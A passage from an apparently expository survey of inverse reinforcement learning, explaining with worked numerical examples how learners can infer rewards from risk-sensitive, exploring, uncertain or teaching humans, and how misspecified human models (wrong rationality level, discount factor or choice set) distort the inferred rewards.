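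Because the function applies to the total, what a person has already collected can affect their next choice. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, someone chooses between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They might take the gamble if they have already won 1,000 euros and the sure 50 if they have won nothing. A learner that records only the state and the action would see the same person making opposite choices in the same situation. (Exponential utility is an exception, since past winnings don't affect the choices it leads to.)

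To see whether people behave this way, the researchers asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step task with money as the reward. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had collected so far. The sample is small and the choices were hypothetical, but the result counts against models in which choices depend only on the current state.

The main negative result is that behaviour in one environment can fit utility functions that disagree about the next. Suppose totals can range from 0 to 2, with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2 to fix the scale. Action A pays 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and action B pays 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. If a person chooses A, the learner can conclude only that U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). Both of these functions satisfy that condition:

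| | U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Value of A | Value of the new B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 |
| Second function | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.748 | 0.597 |

The new B pays 1 with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise 0. A person with the first function switches to B, while a person with the second stays with A. The learner could not have found out which function the person had by watching them in the original environment, however long it watched. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the same can happen when the rewards change instead of the probabilities. Even in the original environment, a policy that is nearly optimal under one function that fits the person's behaviour can be far from optimal under another.

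Several environments solve the problem because each can ask about a different part of the curve. Like Amin and Singh's procedure, the proof adjusts the odds of gambles until the person is indifferent. For a task with two steps, it starts with three choices, in which q is the probability of the better result:

- 1.5 for certain, or 2 with probability q and otherwise 1
- 1 for certain, or 1.5 with probability q and otherwise 0.5
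- 0.5 for certain, or 1 with probability q and otherwise 0.

Each point of indifference gives an equation, such as U(1.5) = q × 2 + (1 − q) × U(1) for the first. The learner can solve the three equations for the three unknown utilities. A risk-neutral person is indifferent at q = 0.5 every time. Someone who needs q = 0.6 every time has U(0.5) = 0.83, U(1) = 1.38 and U(1.5) = 1.75, so their utility curve flattens as the total grows. Once the learner knows U(1), it can use one more gamble to find the utility of any other total.

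The simpler option of a single gamble between 0 and 2 isn't possible in this task. No step has a reward above 1, and both outcomes of a gamble include the same first-step reward, so their totals can't differ by 2.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees all of the person's best choices, including ties, in every possible environment. For limited data, Lazzati and Metelli provide one algorithm to check whether a utility function roughly fits the demonstrations and another to find a function that does. Neither algorithm can distinguish between functions that fit equally well.

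### Learning risk attitude and reward together

Lazzati and Metelli leave open how to infer the utility function and the reward at once. For distorted odds, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, show that a learner can infer the costs and the risk measure together under strong assumptions. The learner has a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost for every state with a risk measure, and the true combination is on the list. The learner can also set the probabilities that the person faces. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal prove that any two candidates lead to different choices in some environment, as long as the states have at least three different costs.

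Suppose a person must accept either a 50 per cent chance of losing 0.5 or a 20 per cent chance of losing 1. A risk-neutral person expects to lose 0.25 from the first and 0.20 from the second, so they take the second. A person who judges each option by the average of its worst 30 per cent of outcomes puts the losses at 0.50 and 0.67, so they take the first. This example has three possible losses (0, 0.5 and 1). With only two, everyone would choose the option with the smaller chance of the larger loss, however much they disliked risk.

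Cheng and colleagues extend the result to tasks without a fixed end, where the learner must also infer the discount factor. They prove that the learner eventually identifies the right candidate even in randomly chosen environments. In simulations, it did so much faster in environments chosen to separate the leading candidates. As with the simulated biases, this success relies heavily on the short list of candidates. The proofs also assume that the person always makes the best choice by their own standards, so a single mistake could count against the true candidate.

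Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward for the same action can vary, as dopamine signals in animals do from one trial to the next. A learner that considers only average rewards can't distinguish a steady reward from a variable one with the same average. Their learner instead searches for random rewards under which anyone who prefers higher returns to lower ones would judge the demonstrator's distribution of returns to be at least as good as that of the learner's own policy.

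This criterion doesn't depend on a particular attitude to risk, but computing a policy for the inferred rewards does. For that step, Wu and colleagues fix a risk measure in advance, by default the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns. Their method can describe how variable a reward is to the demonstrator, but it assumes the demonstrator's attitude to risk instead of inferring it. If the demonstrator were less cautious than assumed, the mismatch could distort the estimated rewards, much as modelling the drivers as risk-neutral made their caution look like a preference for distance.

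## People who are still learning, uncertain or teaching

People can act suboptimally without having any of these biases. Someone new to a town eats bad meals because they don't yet know which restaurants are bad, and a doctor treats a healthy patient because the tests were ambiguous. A cook showing a child how to prepare chicken may wash their hands more often than the job requires. Such behaviour can reveal more about the reward than flawless behaviour would, but only if the person would have acted differently under a different reward.

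### Trying the options

Suppose a new employee is choosing among several restaurants, each with meals that vary in quality around a different average. Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines with unknown payouts. Once the employee has settled on the best restaurant, their choices show only that the others are worse. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) study what an observer can infer from the choices a person makes before settling, without seeing the rewards. They call this the inverse bandit problem.

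A person's regret is the reward they miss by not choosing the best option from the start. Each time they try a worse option, their regret grows by the gap between its average reward and the best option's. Guo and colleagues study people with low regret, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

They first prove a limit on what any learner can find out. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of times the person is expected to try some worse option. There are then two versions of the problem that the learner can't reliably tell apart, and in at least one of them its average error about that option's reward is at least

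(1/16) × 1/√n.

This holds even if the learner knows exactly how the person explores. The person's only information about the option comes from the n rewards they got by trying it, so their choices can't contain more information about it than those rewards did.

Halving this minimum error takes four times as many visits to an inferior restaurant, which an efficient explorer doesn't make. With standard efficient methods, visits to a worse option grow only with the logarithm of the total number of choices. Going from a thousand choices to a million doubles the logarithm, which lowers the minimum error by less than 30 per cent, so a demonstrator who rarely errs reveals little. Guo and colleagues show that with only two options, the best achievable error is roughly proportional to √(gap / regret), so the estimate can be more accurate when the person loses more reward.

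Losing reward while exploring is not enough to show how bad the worse options are. Suppose someone with 1,000 lunches ahead of them picks restaurants at random for the first 100 and then always goes to the one with the best average so far. Their regret is low by Guo and colleagues' definition. But they would have made the first 100 choices the same way whatever the food was like, and the other 900 show only which restaurant had the best average. A learner watching these choices sees dozens of bad lunches but can't tell how bad they were.

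### Reading the gap from the moment of giving up

Exploration becomes informative when its length depends on the rewards. In a method called successive elimination, the person tries all remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls too far behind the leader's. After n tries of each option, out of T choices in all, the person allows each average a margin of error of

C = √(2 ln T / n)

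and drops an option that is 2C or more behind. The learner can calculate C, so it knows that the gap was about 2C when the person gave up. With T = 10,000, an option that the person drops after 295 tries is about 0.5 worse than the best one. An option that survives for 1,179 tries is only about 0.25 worse.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks almost as fast as their limit allows. The learner does nearly as well as if it had seen all the rewards and averaged them. They prove the same for the upper-confidence-bound method, in which the person adds a bonus for rarely tried options to each option's average reward so far, and always picks the option with the highest total. With this method, the learner compares the bonuses around the last time the person switched from the worse option to the best.

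Both estimates require the learner to know the person's method. A more cautious person who allows twice the margin of error would also drop an option after 295 tries if it were 1.0 worse instead of 0.5. A learner that knows the type of method but not the width of the margin can still work out that one option is twice as far behind as another. The same is true of a learner that doesn't know β.

Using only the number of tries does not avoid this. Efficient explorers try an option roughly ln T / gap² times, but the exact multiple differs between options, so a single formula stays wrong by a fixed proportion however long the learner watches.

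An observer can realistically know the explorer's method when the explorer is a computer program. Guo and colleagues give the example of engineers who use a standard algorithm to search for the battery-charging protocol that gives the longest battery life. An observer could use a record of the search to estimate how long batteries last under the protocols the algorithm abandoned. In 2022 the researchers simulated such searches over up to 20 protocols, using lifetimes based partly on real measurements, and the estimates improved as the searches grew longer. People are a harder case because they often explore at random, which these estimators don't cover.

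### What an explorer believes

Random explorers are the subject of *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026). Instead of the true rewards, the learner tries to recover what the person currently believes about them. In the basic version, the person picks an option with probability

q = v((m − κ) / s),

where m is the person's estimate of the option's average reward, s is their uncertainty about it, v is a known rising function and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learner can calculate s from the number of tries if it knows the person's initial uncertainty and how much the rewards vary. It can then reverse v to get m − κ for each option, and κ cancels when it compares two options.

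Suppose there are two options, s is 0.3 for both and v is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who picks the first option 80 per cent of the time believes it is 0.50 better. If the learner overestimates that frequency by 0.9 percentage points, its estimate of the gap rises by 0.02. Someone who picks the first option 99 per cent of the time believes it is 1.40 better, and the same error raises the estimate to 1.85. The method becomes unstable as the person settles on one option, because very different beliefs then lead to nearly the same behaviour. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the person is clearly undecided.

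They prove that their learner's error stays small if the person's choice probabilities and beliefs are close to those the formula would give. But the learner needs to know the choice probabilities at each stage, and a single choice doesn't show them. In one set of simulations, the demonstrator made 500 to 2,000 choices before updating its beliefs, so that the learner could estimate the probabilities by counting. Few people would make that many choices before changing their minds. The person's beliefs may also be wrong. If the new employee had one unlucky meal at a good restaurant and never went back, the learner would infer the employee's low opinion of the restaurant, not how much they would enjoy it.

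### Reactions to experience

Giles and Chan study people who are still learning which actions work, in problems with several states. Their simplest example has two actions, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. With probability ε the fruits are swapped. The reward learner has to infer which fruit the person likes.

Suppose the liked fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β = 1. If ε = 0, a person who has learned the odds picks the action for their favourite fruit 88 per cent of the time. If ε = 0.4, that falls to 60 per cent. If ε = 0.5, the action makes no difference, so the person picks it 50 per cent of the time and the learner finds out nothing about which fruit they prefer.

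A novice starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions, so their first choice is uninformative. Suppose they then set their estimate for the action they took to the value of the fruit they got. They repeat the action 73 per cent of the time if they liked the fruit and 27 per cent of the time if they disliked it, whatever the value of ε. When ε = 0.5, the fruit they get is pure luck, but their response to it still depends on their tastes, so a learner that sees the fruit can learn something about those tastes.

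A novice's behaviour can also distinguish between rewards that a practised person's behaviour can't. In another problem, Giles and Chan chose four rewards that differ only by a constant added to the value of every action in a state. A practised Boltzmann-rational person behaves identically under all four, but a novice's behaviour varies because the constant enters their estimates only for actions they have tried, while estimates for untried actions stay at 0. With β = 5, the reward learner identified the true reward with near certainty within 500 trajectories.

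Whether novices conveyed more than practised people depended on the setting. On the frozen lake, novices conveyed more at β = 2 but less at β = 10. In the random problems, a novice conveyed less in a typical trajectory but more over all 200 trajectories. Giles and Chan attribute this to practised people repeating the same nearly optimal route, while novices react to many different experiences.

The learner gets these benefits only if it allows for the person's learning. On the frozen lake there were 25 possible rewards, so the learner initially gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent. When it treated a novice at β = 2 as practised, that probability had barely risen after 181 trajectories, and treating a practised person as a novice did about as much harm. Inference from the earliest trajectories was affected most, because that is when a novice's behaviour differs most from a practised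 person's. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common habit of letting people practise before recording them. Practice makes the simpler model more accurate, but recording only afterwards leaves out the period in which the person's reactions would have been most informative to a learner with the right model.

Smaller errors did less damage. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ, which sets how much of what follows a novice uses to update their estimates, from the next step alone (λ = 0) to everything (λ = 1). When the true λ was 0.5, the learner gave the true reward a final probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed λ between 0 and 0.8. Errors seem to matter less here than in Guo and colleagues' results, where doubling the margin of error doubles every estimated gap, but Giles and Chan's learner only has to pick the right reward from a list of 25, while Guo and colleagues'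 has to estimate a number.

### A doctor's threshold

Uncertainty can make behaviour informative even if the person has nothing left to learn about their options. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, given everything in their record. Needless treatment has a loss of c, and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. Any four losses, one for each combination of decision and truth, reduce to the single number c, as long as the right decision is always better than the wrong one.

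Treating has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, and not treating has an expected cost of q × (1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q) × c ≤ q × (1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c.

The best rule is therefore to treat everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least the threshold c. A doctor with c = 0.1 considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment. If this doctor sends home a patient with a 9 per cent probability and treats one with 12 per cent, the learner can infer that c lies between 0.09 and 0.12.

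How quickly the learner can narrow this down depends on how many patients fall near the threshold. Let p_c be the density of patients there, so that a fraction of at least p_c × ε have probabilities within ε above c, and as many within ε below. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner's estimate is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and about 370 decisions give a 95 per cent chance of being within one percentage point. If patients near the threshold are only a twentieth as common, the learner needs about 7,400. No method can do better by more than a constant factor.

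If every case is clear, q is always 0 or 1. Every doctor then treats all the heart attacks and nobody else, whatever their c, so no number of decisions reveals c. The same problem arises with a rational person who always takes the action with the positive reward, and the solution is also the same. Each doubtful patient is a gamble, like those in Amin and Singh's procedure, and whether the doctor treats at those odds gives information about their priorities. The doctor may turn out to be wrong about a patient, but the learner's information doesn't come from these errors, and no choice was a mistake given what the doctor knew.

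### Doctors who overlook evidence

Laidlaw and Russell also allow for doctors who don't use the best rule. They reject Boltzmann noise here because, with it, a doctor would sometimes send home patients who are clearly having heart attacks. They instead assume the doctor chooses the best rule from a restricted set, such as the rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate.

If the learner knows the restriction, it can calculate each patient's probability from those two measurements alone and look for the threshold as before. The formula for the number of decisions needed stays the same, but p_c now describes the new probabilities. The main requirement is that raising c never changes a decision from not treating to treating, which is true for any restriction to particular measurements.

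A learner can badly misjudge a doctor's preferences if it doesn't know what information the doctor overlooks. Suppose a patient's full record gives a 60 per cent probability of a heart attack, but blood pressure and heart rate alone suggest 8 per cent. A doctor who looks only at those two measurements, and treats patients when the probability exceeds c = 0.1, sends the patient home. A learner that assumes the doctor used the full record will conclude that c is above 0.6, which would mean that the doctor prefers missing a heart attack to treating someone needlessly.

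In the second model, the learner knows only that the doctor uses one of several sets of measurements. It looks for a set and a threshold that together explain all the decisions. The number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might use. Laidlaw and Russell also have to assume, roughly, that if doctors with different information nearly agree at the true c, they also nearly agree at other values of c. They give an example where this assumption fails and the learner can't determine c.

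The paper proves these results but doesn't test them on doctors' records. They assume that the learner is given the true relationship between patients' records and heart attacks, which in practice it would have to estimate. They also assume that the doctor weighs probabilities accurately. If a doctor treated a 10 per cent chance as though it were 20 per cent, the learner would infer too low a value of c.

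### Several people who each know a little

Laidlaw and Russell also considered a looser description, in which the learner knows only that the doctor's average loss is close to the lowest possible. This isn't enough to determine c, even if the learner sees unlimited decisions. A limit on losses can be much more useful if the learner watches several people with different gaps in their knowledge.

Kim and colleagues work in this setting without an optimal demonstrator. Their "feasible reward set" consists of the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit.

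Suppose three locked cabinets each open with either a red key or a green key. Opening a cabinet gives a reward of 1. Trying the wrong key or leaving the cabinet alone gives 0. There are eight possible reward functions, one for each combination of correct keys. Three colleagues each open the one cabinet they know about and leave the others alone, so each earns 1 out of a possible 3.

If the learner knows that nobody loses more than 2, it can infer that each colleague used the right key, because otherwise they would have lost 3. The learner can then identify all three keys and open every cabinet, which none of the colleagues could do. A learner that assumes frequent actions are good may go wrong here, because two of the three colleagues left each cabinet alone. The limits must also be right. A limit of 3 would rule out none of the eight rewards, and a limit below 2 would rule out all of them,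 including the true one.

Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, an additional demonstrator is certain to help, by shrinking the feasible set, if that person's loss limit is below a threshold. The threshold is the share of time the new person spends on combinations of state and action that nobody has tried before, divided by the number of combinations already tried. With 10 combinations already tried and 30 per cent of the new person's time spent on untried ones, the threshold is 0.03, on a scale where the rewards of all combinations add up to 1.

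The result in the cabinet example depended partly on the short list of eight rewards. Without such a list, the feasible set always includes a reward that is the same everywhere, under which nobody loses anything. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy, such as acting at random.

They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured error by how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best achievable under the inferred reward. The error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. The error of the comparison method, which models demonstrators as noisily rational, fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

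A second test used a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The trained model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The comparison method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

These gains may not come entirely from the loss limits, because choosing a reward by contrast with a poor policy adds another assumption. The limits are also hard to obtain for real people. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, but they acknowledge that a more principled method is still missing.

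### Giving up reward to inform

Unlike these people, a teacher acts to inform the learner, and may accept a lower reward to do so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a person who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the person's reward, so the person gains from whatever the robot learns.

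In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item they prefer, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. The robot can then tell which item the person prefers, but not how strongly.

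Suppose θ = 0.49. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot responds with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00 in total, the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

When staples are the preferred item, making one of each is better if 1 + 50 is more than 92 × (1 − θ), or θ is above 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 0.554. The teacher's behaviour therefore divides the possible values of θ into three ranges instead of two, and conveys 1.39 bits about θ, compared with 1 bit for the expert's.

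Like a useful bias, teaching makes behaviour vary more with the reward. But bias makes a person depart from the best action whether or not anyone is watching, and those departures may reveal nothing that matters. A teacher departs from it only when the information is worth more than the lost reward, so the teacher is rational over the whole game, including the robot's part. A teacher's choices also depend on how they expect the robot to respond. If the robot already knew θ, the teacher would go back to making two staples.

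Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated demonstrations by an expert and by a teacher on a grid with 500 random rewards. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas. The robot made better decisions after watching the teacher, even though it interpreted both demonstrators as noisy experts.

### Showing and doing

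People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 58 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, and participants knew which colours were safe. Half played only for points. The others also knew that someone would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus.

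The people who were showing walked over more of the safe colours than those who were only playing, and stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were only playing. A standard reward-inference algorithm came closer to the tiles' true values, which the experimenters had set, when it learned from the people who were showing, even though it models people as simply doing the task.

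The two groups won about the same number of points. Detours over safe tiles didn't lose any points, so many routes were equally good, and the teachers picked revealing ones. Ho and colleagues also found that a model of teaching fitted the teachers' behavior better than a model of Boltzmann noise, even when the amount of noise could vary, so the detours weren't just carelessness.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to perform a complicated robotics task well than to teach it well, because teaching also requires them to think about how the robot learns.

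The robot can gain more if it expects the person to teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person and a robot who cook together. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Both recipes need bread and meat, so someone who wants soup can signal it by starting with the tomatoes. In the solutions that Malik and colleagues computed for such games, the person sometimes takes an action that would be a poor choice if they were working alone, because it signals their goal more clearly. The robot learns faster because it interprets the action as a signal.

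Their method also works for imperfect teachers. The person can be Boltzmann-rational, as long as the value they give each action accounts for how the robot will respond. The human model must then describe both the person's errors and what they expect the robot to infer. A robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching can draw the wrong conclusions.

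## What happens when the bias is modelled wrongly

Watching a person can make a learner's guess worse if the learner is wrong about how they plan. In the lunch problem, suppose the sandwich is worth 1 as before and the meal across the bridge is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2.2. The person looks only one step ahead, so they eat at the kiosk every day, whatever the meal is worth. A learner that knows how they plan therefore learns nothing about the meal, and its log loss stays at 0.69 however many lunches it watches.

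Another learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2.2. On that assumption, the person goes to the kiosk with a probability of about 0.9 if the meal is worth 0, and about 0.1 if it is worth 2.2. Every trip to the kiosk therefore multiplies the odds that the meal is worthless by 9:

| Lunches watched | Probability given to the better meal | Log loss if the meal is worth 0 | Log loss if it is worth 2.2 | Average |
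|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.59 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 3 in 10 billion | 0 | 21.97 | 10.99 |

The learner's growing confidence can lower its loss by at most 0.69 if the meal is worthless, but raises it without limit if the meal is good, so the average loss rises by about 1.1 with every lunch. The learner cannot detect this from the data, because its model gives a person who dislikes the meal a 35 per cent chance of choosing the kiosk ten times in a row.

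A bad log loss doesn't always mean a bad decision. A learner that had watched nobody would also go to the kiosk, because it would value the bridge at 0.99 on average and the kiosk at 1. But if the better meal is worth 4, the learner that has watched nobody crosses the bridge, which earns 1.8 on average. The learner that has watched one lunch still goes to the kiosk and earns 1, because it is almost certain the meal is worthless.

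### Treating a bias as random slips

Chan and colleagues measured this damage in their random decision problems. For each type of biased person, they compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality with β = 10. Using the wrong model increased the loss by far more than the loss varied between biases under the right model. The loss could be so large that the learner would have done better to keep its prior. Assuming Boltzmann-rationality also greatly harmed inference with the simulated drivers.

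Setting β = 10 probably accounts for part of the damage. At that value, the learner's model gives the person about a 1 in 22,000 chance of taking an action worth 1 less than the alternative. A biased person may take it every time, for a reason the model leaves out. One such choice can cut the odds of the true reward by a factor of 22,000, which adds about 10 to a log loss that starts at 4.16.

Suppose a person on the frozen lake plans at most four steps ahead and stands near a small prize at the bottom of the grid. The larger prize, at the top, is out of range, so they walk to the bottom. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom prize is worth at least nearly as much as the top one, because a Boltzmann-rational person would walk to the bottom only if that were true. But this person never compared the two prizes. A learner with the right model would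 conclude that the nearby prize is worth having and would not change its estimate of the distant one.

### Models that are nearly right

Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases, though not all, it still did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. They then tested learners that assumed the wrong form of myopia. In one test, the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed a low discount factor. A second test reversed the two. Both learners did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality, which is perhaps not surprising, since the two forms of myopia have similar effects. A discount factor of 0.5, for example, gives a reward five steps away only 3 per cent of its full weight, which is nearly the same as ignoring it.

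But beating a learner that assumes rationality is easier than gaining from the bias. To gain, the learner has to do better than it would have done by watching a perfectly rational person. In the lunch problem, let the meal be worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The person discounts by 0.4 a step and is Boltzmann-rational in other respects, with β = 5. The learner watches five lunches and knows β, but may have the discount factor wrong:

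| Assumed discount factor | Average log loss after five lunches |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.64 |
| 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 (the task's own) | 5.91 |

A learner's log loss is 1.39 if it has watched nobody and 0.82 if it has watched a rational person. Assuming a discount factor of 0.5 is therefore much better than assuming 0.9, and better than not watching anyone, but still worse than watching a rational person. The learner gains from the person's irrationality only if it assumes a discount factor of about 0.47 or less.

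Observing more lunches helps only some of these learners. With unlimited data, the learner that assumes 0.45 identifies every meal's value correctly, but the one that assumes 0.5 still mistakes a meal worth 3 for one worth 2, and a meal worth 4 for one worth 3.

Chan and colleagues draw the same distinction in their discussion. They found that approximate models were enough to outperform the Boltzmann assumption, but write that benefiting from irrationality still requires a precise model.

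### How far to trust each choice

A learner with no model of the bias can still choose β, which sets how noisy it assumes the person to be. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether a well-chosen β can substitute for the missing bias model. Their simulated people moved around a grid of 100 tiles in four colours, and the learner had to infer the reward for each colour. The people were myopic, optimistic or extremal (judging a plan largely by its best moment), and they also made Boltzmann-style mistakes.

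The experiment compared three learners by their regret, scaled so that acting on the true reward scores 0 and acting at random scores 1. The first learner assumed β = 1 by default. The second used the β that made the person's behaviour most likely in an earlier set of demonstrations, five for each of four known rewards. The third used the true model of the bias.

Fitting β reduced regret for myopic people and extremal people, although regret often remained much higher than with the true model. For optimists it made no difference. When the person was both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model. The margins of error, around 0.1 each, are too wide to distinguish the last two figures.

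The failure with optimists happened because the β that best described an optimist varied with the reward, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. For extreme optimists, no Boltzmann model matched the behaviour well under any reward.

With severe myopia (a discount factor of 0.1), the problem was instead that the learner couldn't tell which reward was right. A Boltzmann model described the behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well under all the rewards tried.

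Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. They prove that the probability the model gives to a person's suboptimal choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the choice is worth 1 less than the best one, that probability is at most 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.00005 with β = 10.

A small example shows the asymmetry. Suppose there are two equally likely rewards. Under one of them the left action is worth 1 more than the right, and under the other it is worth 1 less. The person's true β is 1, so they choose correctly 73 per cent of the time, and the learner watches five choices:

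| Assumed β | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.68 |

The prior's log loss is 0.69. No β between 0 and 1 can raise the learner's loss above that here, because lowering β only makes the learner give less weight to the choices, until at β = 0 it ignores them. With a β ten times too high, the learner's loss is more than twice the prior's.

In the simulations with myopic people, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the other two, and raising it to 5 left that learner further behind. But when Ghosal and colleagues measured errors in the inferred rewards instead of regret, underestimating β increased those errors.

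In August 2026, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues repeated the test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a newer algorithm that infers a probability distribution over rewards. They simulated experts at four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and paired each expert with learners that assumed each of the four values. They ran this on gridworlds with 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it was set to underestimate the expert's rationality. Overall, slight underestimation again looked safer than overestimation.

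The results of the two studies agree, though Bajgar and colleagues used a less direct measure. They compared how much probability the expert and the learner put on the best action in each state, which doesn't measure how accurate the inferred reward was. Their experts were also Boltzmann-rational, so the learner was wrong only about the amount of noise.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method on real people. Seven participants each pursued five assigned rewards on the coloured grid, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The demonstrations were deliberately hard to give, because the game ran at six steps a second and the marker kept sliding if the participant didn't press a key in time. For each reward, the learner fitted β on the other four.

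Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). A learner that overestimates the reliability of people's demonstrations will keep requesting them when comparisons would be more reliable. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The method also depends on getting people to pursue a known reward, which is possible in a game with points but hard in most of life.

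### A false assumption that helps

In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025), the experts acted optimally with a discount factor of 0.99. The learner did better when it assumed a lower discount factor, which treated the experts as more short-sighted than they were.

Xu and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, one of them from Ng and Russell's original paper, on four kinds of grid task with ten random environments each. They varied the assumed discount factor and the number of expert choices given to the learner, then counted the states in which the learner's policy differed from the expert's. In every task and at every amount of data, the best assumed factor was below 0.99. With limited data, the number of wrong actions first fell and then rose steeply as the assumed factor increased.

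Their explanation is overfitting. A longer horizon gives the learner more policies to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that matches the few observed choices by accident but is wrong elsewhere. A horizon that is too short also causes error, because the learner plans badly. With very few observations, the best discount factor was high, since the learner had to extrapolate to states it had never seen. It fell as the data grew and later rose again.

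A designer can use the data to choose a discount factor. Xu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data, tried 20 discount factors on the rest and kept the one that best predicted the choices they had set aside. This did almost as well as choosing the factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

The result is about copying behaviour in an unchanged environment. The learner used the same low discount factor to infer the reward and to act on it, so errors in the two steps could partly cancel. Nobody checked whether the inferred rewards were closer to the true ones, or whether they would still work if the transitions changed. Skalse and Abate's theorems about myopia give a reason for doubt, since a reward inferred under one discount factor can produce the wrong policy under another.

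### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. If they saw only the flashy packet, the purchase isn't evidence of any of these preferences.

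In the Boltzmann formula, this mistake changes the sum below the line, which runs over the wrong set of options. Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person had considered the best option. They then simulated demonstrations on four grids with patches of lava, using 24 random pairs of sets for each kind of mistake. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options, so a negative figure means that the mistake helped:

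| Options the learner assumes | Did the person consider the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, and more | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's, and others | No | 2.06 |

The first two figures cancel because any case in which the learner's set is too small becomes one in which it is too large when the learner's and person's sets are swapped. The person picks the same option in both cases, because the best one is in both sets, and the learner gains in the second case whatever it lost in the first. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both cases are equally likely, the average regret is exactly zero.

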